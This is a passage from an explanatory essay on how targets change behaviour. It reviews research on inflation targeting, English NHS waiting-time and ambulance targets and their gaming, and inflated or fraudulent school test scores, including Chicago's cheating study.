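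The case for the index's accuracy rests mainly on this separation of roles, since the cross-country studies discussed below did not test whether price indices became less reliable after countries adopted targets. Campbell's example of the US cost-of-living index also supports that case. Economists still argue about how price indices should treat housing and improvements in quality, but those problems are older than the targets. Inflation targeting therefore looks like an exception to Strathern's sentence, at least on accuracy. Some would reply that inflation was never a proxy.

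People's responses to an inflation target may even help the bank. Suppose that

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × g + s

where g is the number of percentage points by which unemployment exceeds its normal rate, and s is a shock to costs, such as dearer oil. This is a simple Phillips curve. If everyone expects 6% inflation, unions ask for 6% more pay, firms plan to raise prices to match, and with no cost shock the bank can get inflation down to 2% only by pushing unemployment 8 points above normal. If people expect 4%, it needs 4 points of extra unemployment. If they believe in the 2% target, it needs none. Gaming pulls a measure away from the goal, but here people who act on the target bring the goal closer.

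King and Lu (2022), in *Credibility and Explicit Inflation Targeting*, define credibility as how likely the private sector thinks the central bank is to carry out its plan. They argue that a bank that keeps its target vague has less influence over expectations and is more exposed to "inflation scares", when markets suddenly expect higher inflation.

Announcing a target seems to have less effect than this theory suggests. Duggal (2026), in *Targeting inflation expectations?*, studied professional forecasts for 32 countries between 1991 and 2019. Because the countries adopted targets at different times, Duggal could compare adopters with countries that had not adopted yet. Forecasts of inflation a year ahead barely moved when a country announced its target or when the target took effect. Actual inflation fell slightly in the first three quarters after the target took effect, before forecasts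 had clearly changed. The study followed each country for only two years after adoption, and professional forecasters may not think the way unions and shopkeepers do. Still, its findings fit King's warning that "a target for inflation is an objective not a determinant of inflation". A target may well be partly self-fulfilling once people believe in it, but the bank has to earn that belief first.

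### How close has inflation stayed to target?

The early results were very good. *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2004) reports that New Zealand's inflation averaged 10.2% from 1985 until the country adopted a target, and 1.9% from then until 2001. The averages fell from 5.5% to 2.4% in Britain and from 4.4% to 1.6% in Canada. King says that inflation in the major Western economies averaged close to 2% from the early 1990s until 2020.

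The financial crisis of 2007–08 was a harder test for Britain. The pound lost 9% of its value in the year before Lehman Brothers failed and a further 19% soon afterwards, which made imports much more expensive. Between mid-2009 and the end of 2012, consumer prices rose by 12.6%, about 5½ points more than they would have at 2% a year. The Bank of England let this happen to avoid adding to unemployment, and inflation was back at 2.0% by the end of 2013. King counts this as a success, but he was governor at the time and is defending his own decision. Still, the episode shows that inflation can miss its target for years without rising out of control.

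In the 2010s some central banks undershot their inflation targets. US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, ran about half a percentage point below target for five years. King thinks the pioneers of inflation targeting would have regarded this as "nirvana".

The miss of 2021–23 was much larger. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and that October it reached 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. King accepts that the war in Ukraine raised food and energy prices, but he also blames central banks. During the pandemic they created a great deal of money while the economy could produce less, and in the first half of 2021 the broad US money supply grew at an annual rate of more than 26%. He says they saw no reason to worry because their models assumed that inflation would always return to target.

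In King's account, central banks made a mistake similar to the one Goodhart described in 1975. For thirty years inflation had returned to about 2% after every disturbance, and central banks came to treat this as a fact about the economy, although it depended on their own actions. Other economists put less weight on money as a cause of the inflation that followed. Whatever the cause, inflation targets did not prevent the worst inflation in decades.

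Inflation came back down after central banks raised interest rates by around 5 percentage points. Core inflation fell more slowly and was still around 4% or more in the United States and Britain in early 2024. Headline inflation in the euro area had fallen to 2.1% by October 2025.

A year later the rate had doubled. Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026) puts it at 4.0% for October 2026, but nearly half of that came from a 21% rise in energy prices. Without energy, inflation was 2.3%, slightly lower than the 2.4% a year earlier. So the energy shock had not yet spread to prices in general, and that spread is what a central bank most needs to prevent. In the United States, inflation was 3.8% on the index the Fed targets, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Data Show Prices Rising Ahead of January 2027 Fed Meeting* (2026). Russia had inflation of about 7% against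 a target of 4%, the newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported, and its central bank expected to return to target in 2027.

Most rich countries therefore controlled inflation well for about three decades, then failed very badly once. The euro area recovered within three years of the peak, but by late 2026 it was missing its target again.

### Did the target bring inflation down?

Inflation also fell in countries that had no inflation target. Ball and Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted a target in the 1990s with thirteen that didn't. For the countries without a target, they split the data at 1993, the average date of adoption.

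| | Average inflation, 1985 to adoption | Average inflation after adoption | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven adopters | 5.84% | 1.88% | 3.96 points |
| Thirteen non-adopters | 3.72% | 1.95% | 1.77 points |

Inflation fell by about 2.2 points more in the adopters, but they also started with higher inflation. Countries with unusually high inflation tend to see it fall whatever they do, because some of it comes from temporary bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Ball and Sheridan compare it to a baseball player in a slump who starts sleeping next to his bat. His average will probably improve, as it would have without the bat.

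To allow for this, they estimated that inflation fell a further 0.78 points for each extra point a country had at the start. The adopters began 2.12 points higher, so their inflation should have fallen by about 1.65 points more even if the target did nothing. This leaves roughly 0.55 points that the target might explain. The estimate has a standard error of 0.35, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about 1.3 points to a small rise. Ball and Sheridan also found no clear benefit for the stability of inflation, for economic growth or for interest rates, but they found no harm.

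Mark Gertler, who commented on the paper when it was published, agreed that earlier studies had overlooked this problem but doubted that Ball and Sheridan had solved it. Suppose high inflation leads a country to adopt a target, and the target then brings inflation down. Starting inflation will predict the fall very well, and a statistical model may wrongly attribute the target's effect to starting inflation. With twenty countries, and adoption so closely tied to past inflation, the effect of the target is hard to separate from the effect of starting inflation.

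Gertler's other objection is more damaging, I think it fair to say for anyone who wants to know whether targets work in general.

Many of the thirteen non-adopters also aimed for low inflation, but by other means. Eight were preparing to join the euro, which committed them to steady exchange rates and low inflation. Germany, one of the eight, also had a money-supply target, as did Switzerland, and both countries kept inflation low. Only four had no announced rule, including the United States, where the Fed had a private goal of 2% from 1996. The study therefore compares public inflation targets with other commitments and with an unannounced target. It can't show what would have happened if central banks had not aimed for low inflation.

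Later work covers more countries and more years. In *Macro Effects of Formal Adoption of Inflation Targeting*, Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani (2023) built a "synthetic twin" for each adopter, a weighted mix of non-adopters chosen to match the adopter's earlier inflation and other characteristics. If the adopter's inflation then falls below its twin's, the target may be the reason. Their VoxEU column, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, reports that targeting significantly lowered inflation in 6 of 23 cases. The journal version of the study, *Macroeconomic effects of formal adoption of inflation targeting*, puts the share at about a third.

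A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about one of the 23 countries by chance, so six is more than chance would easily produce. The lack of a significant result in the other 17 doesn't prove that the target did nothing there. But the benefit is much less regular than the early record suggested. Inflation fell over the following three years in all nine of the first adopters, but in only about half of the countries that adopted after 2000. Some of these later adopters may already have had low inflation.

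Bhalla and his co-authors also take seriously the economist Kenneth Rogoff's argument that globalization held prices down. Median inflation fell in countries with and without targets, in both rich and developing economies, which is consistent with a worldwide cause. It is also consistent with central banks everywhere becoming less tolerant of inflation, whether or not they announced a target. The formal target probably helped some countries, but by much less than one would infer from the before-and-after figures.

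### Did it do harm elsewhere?

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, financial stability could be the task that a central bank neglects. King calls this perhaps the most fundamental criticism of inflation targeting, since low and stable inflation did not prevent the banking crisis of 2007–08. The economist David Beckworth goes further in a study summarised in the Mercatus Center's *Inflation Targeting*, arguing that inflation targeting works badly under large shocks and contributes to financial instability.

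Rose (2020), in *iPhones, iCrises and iTargets*, credits inflation targeting with almost eliminating international currency crises. He and Beckworth could both be right, because a currency crisis differs from a domestic banking collapse. A country that lets its exchange rate float has no fixed rate for speculators to attack, but its banks can still make bad loans.

A critic who blames the inflation target for the banking crisis would need to show that central banks without a target would have acted sooner against the boom in credit and house prices. The American case doesn't settle this, because the Fed had no public target when the crisis began but did have a private one. King thinks a central bank may sometimes be right to miss its inflation target for a while to reduce the risk of a crisis, though he considers it highly uncertain whether officials can spot a dangerous boom and correct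 it in time. Many central banks now use separate limits on lending to reduce that risk, so they can still use the interest rate to control inflation.

### When good control hides the cause

A thermostat raises a puzzle about Goodhart's own version of the law. The boiler burns more gas on a cold day than on a mild one, but the room stays at 20 degrees. Someone who compared gas use with room temperature would find no relation and might conclude that the boiler doesn't heat the room.

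The same thing can happen with interest rates. Suppose that

inflation = 2 + s − 0.5 × r

where s is a shock that the bank sees coming and r is how far it sets the interest rate above its neutral level, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. To cancel the shock completely, the bank sets r at twice s.

| Shock (s) | Interest rate above neutral (r) | Inflation | Inflation if the bank had done nothing |
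|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 2% | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| −1 | −2 | 2% | 1% |

The interest rate moves a good deal and inflation doesn't move at all. A correlation with something that never changes is undefined, but if we add small shocks that the bank can't foresee, inflation varies around 2% for reasons unrelated to the interest rate, and the correlation is zero.

Suppose that before the bank had a target, it moved the interest rate for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the shocks had a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between the interest rate and inflation would have been −0.71. Once the bank starts using the relation for control, the correlation goes to zero, as Goodhart's remark predicts. Yet the effect of the interest rate stays at half a point, and the policy is a complete success.

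Partial control can be even more misleading. If the bank cancels only half of each shock, inflation in the three rows is 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, with the highest inflation when the interest rate is highest. The correlation between the interest rate and inflation is then +1, as though raising the rate caused inflation.

Milton Friedman used the thermostat analogy to explain why money growth and inflation no longer moved together in America. A blog post, *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, quotes his view that the Fed seems to have acquired a thermostat around 1985. After that, it adjusted the money supply to offset changes in output and velocity, so prices became steadier and the old correlation faded. This explanation requires steady inflation, so it can't account for the failure of the British money equations in the early 1970s, when inflation was unstable.

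The Phillips curve may have disappeared from national statistics in the same way. As an alternative to Lucas's explanation, Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro showed in their 2019 paper *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* that a central bank doing its job well can hide a Phillips curve that still holds.

The earlier equation shows how. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and the bank dislikes both inflation and unemployment. When spending surges, unemployment falls and inflation rises, so the bank raises the interest rate and cancels both effects, and neither shows up in the data. When costs rise, the bank can't bring down inflation without raising unemployment. Suppose it accepts one extra point of inflation for each extra point of unemployment. A cost shock of +1.5 then gives unemployment 1 point above normal and inflation of 3%. A shock of −1.5 gives unemployment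 1 point below normal and inflation of 1%. On a graph, inflation rises with unemployment, even though an extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by half a point for any given cost shock.

Ball and Sheridan's figures fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. In the decades before inflation targeting, each point of output above its trend raised inflation by 0.35 points a year in the countries that later adopted targets, and by 0.27 points in the others. Afterwards the figures fell to 0.18 and 0.17. The relation weakened in both groups, and both had brought inflation under control.

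McLeay and Tenreyro looked for the Phillips curve across American metropolitan areas, because the Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country and can't offset a boom in one city and a slump in another. They found a clearer link between low unemployment and high inflation there than in the national figures. A central bank that relied on the national figures and stopped responding to unemployment would soon discover that the link still existed.

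## Did hospital waiting-time targets work?

English hospitals in the 2000s, unlike central banks, supplied the figures on which the government judged them. Managers could lose their jobs over bad figures, so they had a motive and an opportunity to manipulate them. Researchers could also study these targets unusually well, partly because Scotland and Wales ran similar health services without the same penalties.

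### Targets and penalties

The National Health Service (NHS) funds hospital care from taxes and charges patients nothing, so care is rationed by queuing. Someone who needs a planned operation sees a family doctor, waits for an appointment with a specialist, and then waits again for admission to hospital. In 1997 waits averaged about 23 weeks, and some patients waited more than 18 months. In 2000 the government announced a maximum wait for admission that would fall each year. Scotland, which took charge of its own health service in 1999, also had a maximum but did little to enforce it.

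| Deadline | Maximum wait in England | Maximum wait in Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | 18 months | 12 months |
| March 2002 | 15 months | 12 months |
| March 2003 | 12 months | 12 months |
| March 2004 | 9 months | 9 months |
| December 2005 | 6 months | 9 months |

England's waiting-time limit fell to 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. From December 2004, a separate target required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes.

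From 2001 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 indicators, with a few "key targets" counting most. Managers of poorly rated hospitals risked dismissal, while well-rated hospitals gained more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning. Hospitals later faced fines too. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the four-hour target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

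### England against Scotland

Waits might have fallen without the targets, since the government was also spending much more on health. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) used Scotland as a comparison to estimate what would have happened without them. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same years. If waits fall by 10 days in England and 4 in Scotland, the estimated effect of the targets is a 6-day reduction. This is right only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Their trends before 1999 were statistically the same, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

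The share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data source. The share who had waited more than a year fell by 2 to 3 points more, a cut of about 60%. So the longest waits, which the government had targeted first, fell the most proportionally.

The study's data also allow a check on the accuracy of the official figures, though the study did not look for side effects. Officials judged hospitals by a quarterly count of people still waiting. Hospitals also recorded how long each patient had waited by the time they were admitted, but officials did not use those records to judge anyone. The admission records show a less clear improvement than the official count, perhaps because the count left out any time for which a hospital had suspended a patient from the list. The official count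 therefore probably overstated the improvement. But both sources show a similar fall in waiting relative to Scotland, so a good part of the improvement was real.

Scotland's published figures were misleading in a different way. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting, but the government's statistics left out 28% of them. Some had turned down an appointment or were temporarily unavailable, and others had conditions that officials considered a low priority. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but with the missing patients included, Scotland would have failed its own 12-month guarantee. Scotland had weak penalties and at least as much trouble with accuracy as England, where penalties were harsh. This is evidence against blaming inaccurate waiting lists on "terror" alone.

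### What hospitals did to their lists

A year later, the same team tested both the accuracy of the lists and the effect on patients in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), using a tenth of England's planned admissions and half of Scotland's from 1997 to 2004. They estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days. For a patient who waited longer than nine-tenths of the others, the cut was 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

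After allowing for a trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by 12 days in Scotland and fell by less than a day in England, so most of the estimated 13-day benefit is an increase that England avoided. If Scotland's own reforms lengthened its waits, the estimate wrongly counts that increase as an effect of English targets. But waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a path similar to Scotland's, which makes a purely Scottish explanation less likely. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England with Wales and also concluded that the English regime reduced waits.

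English hospitals added about 7% more patients to their waiting lists than the Scottish comparison predicts and admitted about 11% more, so they didn't shorten their queues by letting fewer people join. They also didn't send patients home sooner or admit fewer emergencies. Patients didn't pile up just below the maximum wait either. The falling limit probably helped prevent this, because a patient waiting 11 months under a 12-month limit would break the 9-month limit the following year.

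To look for gaming, Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital. They counted the patients who would break the limit by the end of the quarter unless the hospital treated them first, and divided by the number on the list. When this share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital responded in three ways over the quarter:

- it admitted about 40 more patients
- it removed about 14 more patients from the list without treating them
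- it suspended about 8 more patients, which stopped their clocks.

For every 40 extra patients they treated, hospitals removed about 22 others from the count, temporarily or permanently. Some of these removals may have been legitimate, since patients die, recover or get treatment elsewhere, and a manager about to miss a target has a new reason to check. Others were probably gaming. In a court case involving the BBC, witnesses alleged that senior managers had moved patients close to the 18-month limit to a list that didn't count towards the target. Propper and colleagues concluded that the extra removals and suspensions either reflected better management or were too few to affect patients' health overall.

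Their evidence on health is mostly about deaths. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, against an average of 1.7%. Among heart-attack patients it fell by 2.1 points more, against an average of 15.8%. Limits on the wait for planned operations are unlikely to have saved heart-attack patients, so something else was probably improving English hospitals at the same time, and it may have shortened waits as well. The comparison among English hospitals is more useful because they all had the same national policy. Death rates were neither higher nor lower at the hospitals under more pressure.

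This is decent evidence that the targets did not cause patient deaths, but it leaves much possible harm unexamined. The study could not follow people whom hospitals had removed from the list, some of whom may never have had treatment. It also could not establish whether the targets made urgent patients wait longer. The share of urgent cases admitted within two weeks fell by about 2 percentage points relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the targets.

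### The spike at four hours

Waiting times in English emergency care improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006 under the four-hour target. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman checked data from all 155 English hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) for the harmful side effects that doctors and journalists had predicted, and found no evidence of any of them.

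Data on how long patients spend in English emergency departments show a huge spike just before four hours. Data from a large American hospital without the four-hour target show no such spike. The spike could have several causes, with very different consequences for patients.

| What staff do | Does the patient leave sooner? | What else the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Write down 3 hours 58 minutes for someone who left after 4 hours 20 | No | Invented times that favour certain digits |
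| Order tests and reach decisions faster | Yes | More tests early on, and health the same or better |
| Send a patient to a ward before finishing the assessment | Yes, but the patient may simply wait on the ward | More admissions, with little treatment afterwards |
| Attend to patients near the limit and leave others until later | Some do, while others wait longer | Fewer patients than expected leaving well before the limit |

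The spike shows that people responded to the target, but its shape alone doesn't show whether they gamed it or treated patients faster. Economists measure such spikes with bunching analysis, which they first developed for tax thresholds. They fit a smooth curve to the parts of the data that the threshold shouldn't affect, then extend it through the rest to estimate what would have happened without the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts that 1,000 patients would leave in the last hour before the limit and 900 after it. If the records show 1,500 before and 400 after, the target apparently moved 500 patients from after the limit to before it.

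Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied this method to 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the government had relaxed the target from 98% to 95%. They assumed the target affected only patients who stayed between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes. Within that range, it cut the average stay by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients whose departure it moved from after the limit to before it left 59 minutes sooner on average.

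Gruber and colleagues tested the accuracy of the recorded waiting times as well as the target's effect on patients. If staff record times honestly to the minute, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. From the deviations they found, they estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. This test couldn't detect a clerk taking exactly 30 minutes off every late time, since the final digit wouldn't change. But hospitals that could fake times so easily would presumably have avoided the fines, and 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12.

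Gruber and colleagues found that the target changed medical decisions. Affected patients had slightly more tests, and their chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about an eighth. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so many of them seem to have been made to meet the target. They were still expensive because the government paid hospitals for each admission, and the total cost of care over 30 days rose by about 5%. Kelman and Friedman had found no such distortion, but they studied the target's early years and, unlike Gruber and colleagues, could not follow individual patients.

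The share of affected patients who died within 30 days fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. For deaths within a year, the reduction was 3% of a much larger number. Gruber and colleagues found that deaths fell most for the diagnoses where stays had shortened most. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell about as much as at other times. This suggests that faster care reduced deaths and that the extra admissions were mostly wasteful.

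The 14% would be less trustworthy if staff had hurried healthier patients through, because deaths among patients moved before the limit would then look low for reasons unrelated to speed. But the patients they moved were similar in age to the rest, were just as likely to have come by ambulance, and had slightly worse medical histories, which would make a benefit harder to see. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, which is large for a saving of 21 minutes. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England that also linked delay to death. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission, an increase of about 1.2 percentage points, but that delay was much longer than 21 minutes.

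The estimate also covers only part of the target's effect. It compares hospitals in 2011–13 with how the same hospitals would have performed with the same staff and computer systems but no deadline. It therefore leaves out any good or harm done by the hiring and software purchases that hospitals had made over the previous decade to meet the target. It also can't show that hospitals in other countries would respond as well. Some hospitals in New Zealand met a six-hour target by discharging patients to short-stay units that existed only on paper.

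### Eight minutes for an ambulance

Ambulance services gamed their target more obviously, and their reported figures improved greatly. Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) gives results for 17 services, which were meant to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In the year to March 2000, only one service exceeded 75%, and two reached fewer than 40%. In the year to March 2005, after star ratings had begun, 14 exceeded 75% and the worst reached 71%. The Welsh service had the same target without the ratings, and stayed at about 50% from 2001 to 2004.

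But recorded ambulance response times bunched just below eight minutes, with suspiciously few just above. Faster driving alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern, because crews can't easily time their arrival to the second. Bevan and Hood report that government inspectors found a third of services had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Services could also gain time under the rules, because until 2008 the clock started only after the call handler had established where the patient was and what was wrong. A slow conversation therefore didn't add to the recorded time.

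These findings concern the accuracy of the records, not how many patients lived or died. They also can't easily explain the whole improvement. A service that really reached 40% of calls in time would have to falsify nearly a third of its records to report 71%. Inspectors might miss some falsified records, and a service could also improve its figures by moving difficult calls into a less urgent category, but the slowest services probably did get faster.

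Bevan and Hood argue more broadly that a minister who sees a met target can't tell whether the service is doing well everywhere, the service is doing well on the target but badly on everything else, staff have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or staff have altered the data. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter gave Tony Blair an example of a target whose purpose had been defeated. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many surgeries refused to book appointments any further ahead. The reported waits could be accurate even though a patient who wanted an appointment next Thursday had to ring again on Tuesday.

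Care without a target could suffer too. Patients in no immediate danger, whose calls were classed as "green", sometimes waited several hours. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* attributes these waits to the absence of a target for green calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this, although green patients may also have waited a long time before the eight-minute target was introduced. A later review changed the target for the most urgent calls to seven minutes, and the clock now stops only when the right kind of vehicle arrives.

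### Mid Staffordshire

Critics of NHS targets most often cite Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Between about 2005 and 2009, poor care there seriously harmed patients, and staff left some without water, pain relief or help to reach the toilet. Robert Francis, a barrister who led two inquiries, concluded in his 2013 report that the trust had pursued national waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and the greater independence of "foundation" status at the expense of acceptable care. A nurse testified that senior colleagues in the emergency department had told staff to falsify waiting times to appear to meet the four-hour target.

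It is harder to say how much of the harm the targets caused. Every hospital in England had the same targets, and few if any failed their patients so badly. Mid Staffordshire also set out to save £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts. With too few nurses, work on the four-hour target took effort away from patients on the wards, whose care no target covered. Without the pressure to save money, the distortion would probably have been tolerable rather than disastrous.

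The scandal at Stafford doesn't refute the studies of average effects, because the targets could have saved lives across 184 emergency departments and still contributed to terrible care in one of them. The death rates that Propper and colleagues measured would also have missed most of what went wrong on the wards, since a patient can suffer days of thirst and humiliation without dying. Their data stop in March 2006, when the worst period at Stafford was just beginning.

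### After the pressure eased

The government abolished star ratings in the mid-2000s and relaxed the four-hour target in 2010. In 2015 it cut the fine for each late patient from about $300 to $170. Hospitals last met the 95% standard for the four-hour target nationally in July 2015. By then the 18-week standard required them to start treating 92% of patients within 18 weeks of referral, and they last met it in February 2016.

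Waits may have grown because the terror had gone, but budgets also grew more slowly in the 2010s, the population aged, and the pandemic then stopped much planned treatment. No comparison as good as the one with Scotland separates these causes. The later record does show that a published target can stay in force for a decade while hospitals miss it every month. The English targets of the 2000s came with money as well as threats, and Propper and colleagues suggest that hospitals find it easier to reorganise when resources are generous.

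The present government has promised to restore the 18-week standard by July 2029. In the meantime it has accepted less than 95% for emergency departments, and NHS England asked hospitals to reach 78% by March 2026 and 82% a year later. In October 2026 the Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) asked whether progress towards the 18-week standard was stalling. Turner's *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (2026) reported that the list had grown for two months in a row, to 7.37 million treatments in August. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges that performance has stabilised but that the NHS is unlikely to achieve any of the government's goals.

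NHS England announced in *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) that emergency departments had dealt with a record number of patients within four hours. That record could reflect higher attendance alone. If 5% more people attend and the share dealt with on time stays the same, the number dealt with on time also rises by 5%. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that improvements in emergency care remained smaller and slower than hoped, according to Healthcare Today's *Few improvements in A&E* (2026). In *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, written for a campaigning news site, Lister (2026) complained that another official boast in November rested on a very small improvement, visible only "from certain angles".

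The government and its critics have also disagreed since 2025 about who should be on the waiting list. NHS England has paid hospitals to check their records and remove people who no longer need treatment, a process it calls validation. Critics object that this shrinks the list without anyone getting an operation. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 people waiting, adds 1,000 in a month and treats 900. The list should grow to 10,100, so if the hospital reports 9,900, it has removed 200 people for other reasons. A minister who announces that the list has fallen by 100 would mislead people about treatment, even though the figure is correct, because the hospital treated fewer people than it added.

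Both sides have a point, because checking records can make a waiting list more accurate while making its trend misleading. If all 200 had died, moved away or appeared on the list twice, 9,900 is the better count of people who need care. But last month's figure still included them, so the fall of 100 reflects only better record-keeping. Removals also happened in the early 2000s, when about 15% of the people who left English waiting lists each quarter did so without admission. But a payment for removing names adds a motive to remove people who still need treatment, much as the threat of dismissal did twenty years earlier. Auditors could estimate how often this happens by asking a random sample of the people removed whether they still need the operation.

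## What happened when test scores became targets?

People apply Campbell's law to schools more often than to any other institution, partly because a test score is a looser proxy than a waiting time. A hospital's waiting times record how long patients actually waited, whereas a 40-question reading test shows only how a child handles those 40 questions. The score is useful if the child would do about as well on other questions the examiners could have asked. Once teachers' jobs depend on the score, they have a reason to prepare the class for those 40 questions and neglect everything else.

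### Comparing two tests

Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds any rise in what pupils know. Researchers look for it by comparing scores on the test that carries rewards and penalties with scores on a second test of the same subject that carries few or none. Children who have become better readers should do better on both.

In the United States the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools for each state, subject and grade. It publishes results for states and some large cities, but not for individual schools or pupils. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so a teacher would gain little by preparing a class for the test.

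Daniel Koretz, a Harvard testing specialist, compared Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on the state test with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). From 1992 to 1994, the state scores rose sharply while the NAEP scores fell slightly. Koretz called the state gains "bogus", according to Education Week (2008). In Texas, minority pupils made large gains on the state test during the 1990s but much smaller ones on NAEP.

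Kentucky, a state known for inflated scores, later made real progress. Its NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, though critics could object that the 1998 sample left out some pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes how a researcher compared the missing pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported and statistically significant. This comparison doesn't show that the testing caused the gain.

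Richard Phelps, a critic of the research on score inflation, argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that there is little evidence that high stakes cause it. He points out that one of the main studies took place in an unnamed school district and used unnamed tests. He also objects that the researchers blame coaching and dismiss deliberate cheating as a cause.

The evidence for a gap between the two kinds of test is now much broader. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared trends in state and NAEP reading and maths scores across the United States from 2009 to 2024, leaving out any period in which a state had changed its test or pass marks. Every two years, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Two earlier studies, of four states in the 1990s and 26 states in 2003–05, had put the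 gap at 0.08.

| Period | Average change on state tests | Average change on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.094 | +0.038 |
| 2011–13 | +0.043 | +0.045 |
| 2013–15 | +0.084 | −0.001 |
| 2015–17 | +0.033 | −0.007 |
| 2017–19 | +0.038 | −0.018 |
| 2019–22 | −0.154 | −0.126 |
| 2022–24 | +0.050 | −0.002 |

The changes are in standard deviations. From 2013 onwards, the state results alone suggested that schools were improving steadily apart from the pandemic, while NAEP showed no improvement. But the gap between the two disappeared in 2011–13 and reversed during the pandemic, and the figure for 2013–15 comes from only 26 comparisons because most states were changing their tests.

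Part of the gap may come from differences in how the tests weight topics, rather than from inflation. Suppose fractions make up a quarter of a state's test and a tenth of NAEP. If pupils' marks on fractions rise by 20 points and nothing else changes, the state score rises by 5 points and the NAEP score by 2, although the pupils have learned what the state wanted them to learn. Reardon and colleagues say their results fit both this explanation and inflation, and they don't try to separate the two.

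They also found that state scores remain useful, because NAEP's small samples make its two-year trends noisy. An analyst can estimate a state's NAEP trend by taking the average NAEP change and adding a little under a quarter of the difference between the state's trend on its own test and other states' trends on theirs. This estimate has a typical error of 0.025 standard deviations, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's own figure for a single state. The corrected high-stakes scores therefore track the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's published results do, but calculating the correction requires NAEP data.

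### Cheating in Chicago

Some score inflation is fraud. Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, mainly to show parents and teachers how a child was doing. The city then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. It also made pupils in certain grades repeat the year if they scored too low. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used pupils' answers from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often teachers or administrators cheated.

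They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. They ranked each class's gain against all others on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 1.71, close to the maximum of 2. Pupils with an excellent teacher keep most of what they learned, so their class might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, for a score of only 1.06.

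Jacob and Levitt also looked for unusual patterns in pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of correct answers on many pupils' sheets. They measured how unlikely each class's most suspicious block of identical answers was, how closely pupils' answers matched over the whole test, whether the matches were concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. They then ranked the classes on each measure and added up the squares of each class's ranks.

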